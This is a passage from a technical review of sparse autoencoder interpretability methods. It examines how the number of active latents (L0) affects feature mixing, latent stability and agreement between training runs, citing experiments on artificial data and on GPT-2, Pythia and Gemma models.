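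The amount of mixing depends on how often features are left out. Suppose all strengths are 1 and, among the tokens on which latent i is active, feature j is present but left out on 10%, present and active on 20%, and absent on the rest. The formulas in the proof then give the lowest error when ε is 0.09, a tilt of about 5 degrees. A modest shortage on a few tokens would therefore distort a latent without making it unrecognisable.

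BatchTopK can avoid much of this by using three latents on some tokens and seven on others. In the 50-feature data, the number of features varied between samples, and a correct average was still enough to recover all 50 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK separately, but expect it to behave the same way. TopK may do worse, because it leaves features out only on tokens that contain many others. Even features that are independent overall can then become associated on the tokens where one of them is left out.

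*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of a fixed count. The data were generated from 3,072 directions, each present independently, so the number present per sample averaged 60 with a standard deviation of about 8. A TopK SAE with k = 60 learned directions with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones, the same as a ReLU SAE, whose count could vary. When the number of true directions doubled, the average cosine fell to 0.81 for TopK but only to 0.97 for ReLU. The equal scores in the first test suggest that a fixed count does little harm when the true number varies by about an eighth. TopK's larger drop in the second could be due to the fixed count, but the two designs also train differently.

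Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report one case where L0 may be too low and too high at once, though for different latents rather than different tokens. They projected Gemma activations onto the dictionary directions of a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750. Most projections were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a large group of projections was very high, which suggests more. They think some latents were active too often and others too rarely because they all shared one threshold. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK on probing tasks when L0 was high. This fits their explanation, although the two designs also have different losses.

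None of these experiments sorts tokens by the number of features they contain and then measures the damage from each kind of mistake. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,384 known directions, could support such a test because it records which features are present in every sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that L0 controls a trade-off between precision and recall on this benchmark. Precision is the share of a latent's activations on which its feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent detects. An average over samples doesn't show whether the missed features come from samples with many features and the false detections from samples with few.

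*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to train five SAE designs at seven values of L0 between 15 and 45. It also includes a perfect SAE, which contains the first 4,096 true directions and activates each one exactly when its feature is present. The number of directions it activates on each sample is therefore the correct count for a dictionary of that size. Researchers could train three SAEs with the same average L0, one using the correct count for each sample, one using TopK and one using BatchTopK, and compare the directions they learn. This would separate the effect of the average L0 from the effect of how active features are distributed across samples.

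### Latents near the cutoff

The paraphrase tests by Huang and colleagues showed that a latent can also be unreliable because it only just qualifies as active. The decline they found as k grows was in rare latents, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations. Latents active on at least half of all activations stayed active more than 95% of the time, both with 3,072 latents and k = 32 and with 12,288 latents and k = 128. The test excluded latents rarer than 0.5%, which made up about three quarters of the working latents in the larger SAE.

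They attribute the decline to k itself, but a larger k also brings latents with weaker scores into the average, and these drop out more often. In the SAE with k = 128, latents with an average rank of 10 dropped out 0.6% of the time, compared with 20% for those with an average rank of 41 and 83% for those near rank 88. The average can therefore fall even if each of the original latents is as stable as before.

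The dropout rate of 94.1% for latents nearest the cutoff is probably too high. The groups in that analysis contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs, so they seem to include every latent that TopK selected. Some of these had negative scores on the original text, so they were never active and couldn't drop out.

A check on a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope avoids this problem. It covers 9,174 cases in which a latent was above its threshold on the original text. In the 10% of cases closest to the threshold, the latent dropped out 61.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% in the 10% furthest from it. Letting the count vary therefore doesn't remove the instability, since every threshold has some latents just above it.

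The main test also differs from ordinary use of an SAE because Huang and colleagues encoded the average activation of all the tokens in a text, up to 64, instead of encoding each token separately. An average combines the concepts of many tokens, which probably puts more features near the cutoff than a single token would.

Their repair adds a loss that compares each text with its paraphrase. It works in three steps:

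1. Find the latents that are active on the original text.
2. On the paraphrase, find the eight latents that fall just below the cutoff.
3. Penalise any latent from step 1 whose score on the paraphrase isn't slightly above the scores from step 2.

On GPT-2 texts not used to choose the method, the share of rare latents that stayed active rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, while reconstruction error hardly changed. The share rose by 1.7 percentage points on a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. A simpler approach, widening the gap between selected and rejected scores on every input, quadrupled the error and made rare latents less stable.

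The repair may mostly make these latents more active in general. In a separate check, the share of cases in which a latent stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%. But the share in which it was active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text rose almost as much, from 45.2% to 50.7%. Only about one point of the 6.5-point improvement was specific to the text's meaning.

### Stable cues and spread-out variation

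A limited count can also favour simple features over complicated ones without mixing them. Ma and colleagues analyse a model that combines a constant cue of strength a, such as the word "wait", with random variation over n other directions. The random part has total variance b² and represents the many ways of wording and organising the same reasoning. They assume the dictionary already contains all the right directions, so any loss comes from the choice of active latents.

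With an L1 penalty of weight λ₁, the expected share of the random part that reaches the code is at most

√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ₁√n/(2b)

The cue's value is a − λ₁/2 for every n. TopK leaves the cue out with probability at most 2n exp(−na²/(2b²)), which approaches zero as n grows. The table gives the expected share of the random part that is kept when a = b = 1.

| Directions n | L1 penalty, λ₁ = 0.2 | TopK, k = 10 |
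|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 15% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 8% |

Under the L1 penalty, the cue has a value of 0.9 in every row. A researcher looking for latents that separate reasoning from other text would therefore find the cue and miss most of the rest. This differs from the mixing in *Sparse but Wrong* because the random part here averages zero and is independent of the cue, so tilting the cue's latent towards it has no benefit.

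The tests on language models fit this account. Inserted words alone didn't activate some of the latents. For many of these, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning text that didn't. No latent met all the criteria for a feature that represents reasoning. However, Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which tests of single latents would miss. They used 22 set-ups with different models, layers and datasets, but didn't test whether a higher L0 on the same activations would preserve more of the reasoning. According to the theory, it would, but only if k grew almost in proportion to n.

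### Agreement between training runs

If one value of L0 allowed an SAE to find the true features, separate training runs with that value should agree. Choi and colleagues compared runs on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and two vision models, with an L0 of about 32, 64 or 128. They matched the directions from different runs and averaged the cosines. Six existing SAE designs scored about 0.71 on average, and ConSDL, the method Choi and colleagues developed, scored 0.84. Raising L0 seems to have added fewer well-matched directions than enlarging the dictionary did.

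ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the best code under an L1 penalty, so the number of active latents can vary, and then refits their values without the penalty. It also discourages similar latents from being active together. On Pythia-160M, a version with neither refitting nor the similarity rule scored 0.29 with an L0 of 113, and adding the refitting raised the score to 0.84 with an L0 of 108. Two methods with almost the same average count can therefore differ greatly in agreement.

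Agreement between runs is a useful but incomplete test of whether features are correct. In the artificial data, it correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionary matched the true directions. But the comparison covered different methods and dictionaries on data with an average of 60 features present, so it doesn't show that agreement peaks at the correct L0. Separate runs could also agree on wrong features, because mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same in every run. Two SAEs with too low an L0 could therefore easily learn the same mixtures.

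### Is there a correct count?

Many SAE papers treat the choice of k as a trade-off between a short description and an accurate one. On this view, 32 latents per token are better for reading and 200 are better for close reconstruction, but neither number is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off curve on which no point stands out, which supports this view.

*Sparse but Wrong* largely refutes the argument from smooth curves. A curve of error against L0 can be smooth even when one L0 is correct, because each dictionary on the curve has adapted to its own L0, partly by mixing features when L0 is low. With JumpReLU on the 50-feature data, a wide range of penalties led to an L0 near 11, which suggests that training can sometimes settle on the right value.

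There are better reasons to doubt that real activations have a single correct count. In the artificial data, each feature is one direction that is either present or absent, but language models may represent some concepts as curves or surfaces, and a concept such as formality can be present to any degree. The best L0 also changes with the size of the dictionary, and there is no agreed size. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using the worst L0 instead of the best lowered probing scores by less than a tenth.

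For dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on models of this size, the evidence supports avoiding very low average counts, but not setting the count equal to the local dimension. When artificial features vary in strength, the number present is also the local dimension, so the correct L0 equals the average of m. In language models the correct L0 and the average of m seem to differ greatly, because an L0 of 200 is about ten times the dimension that researchers have estimated for the middle layers of similar models. Those estimates may be too low, but some of the gap is expected if many concepts, such as a passage's language or topic, are present on a token without varying among its neighbours.
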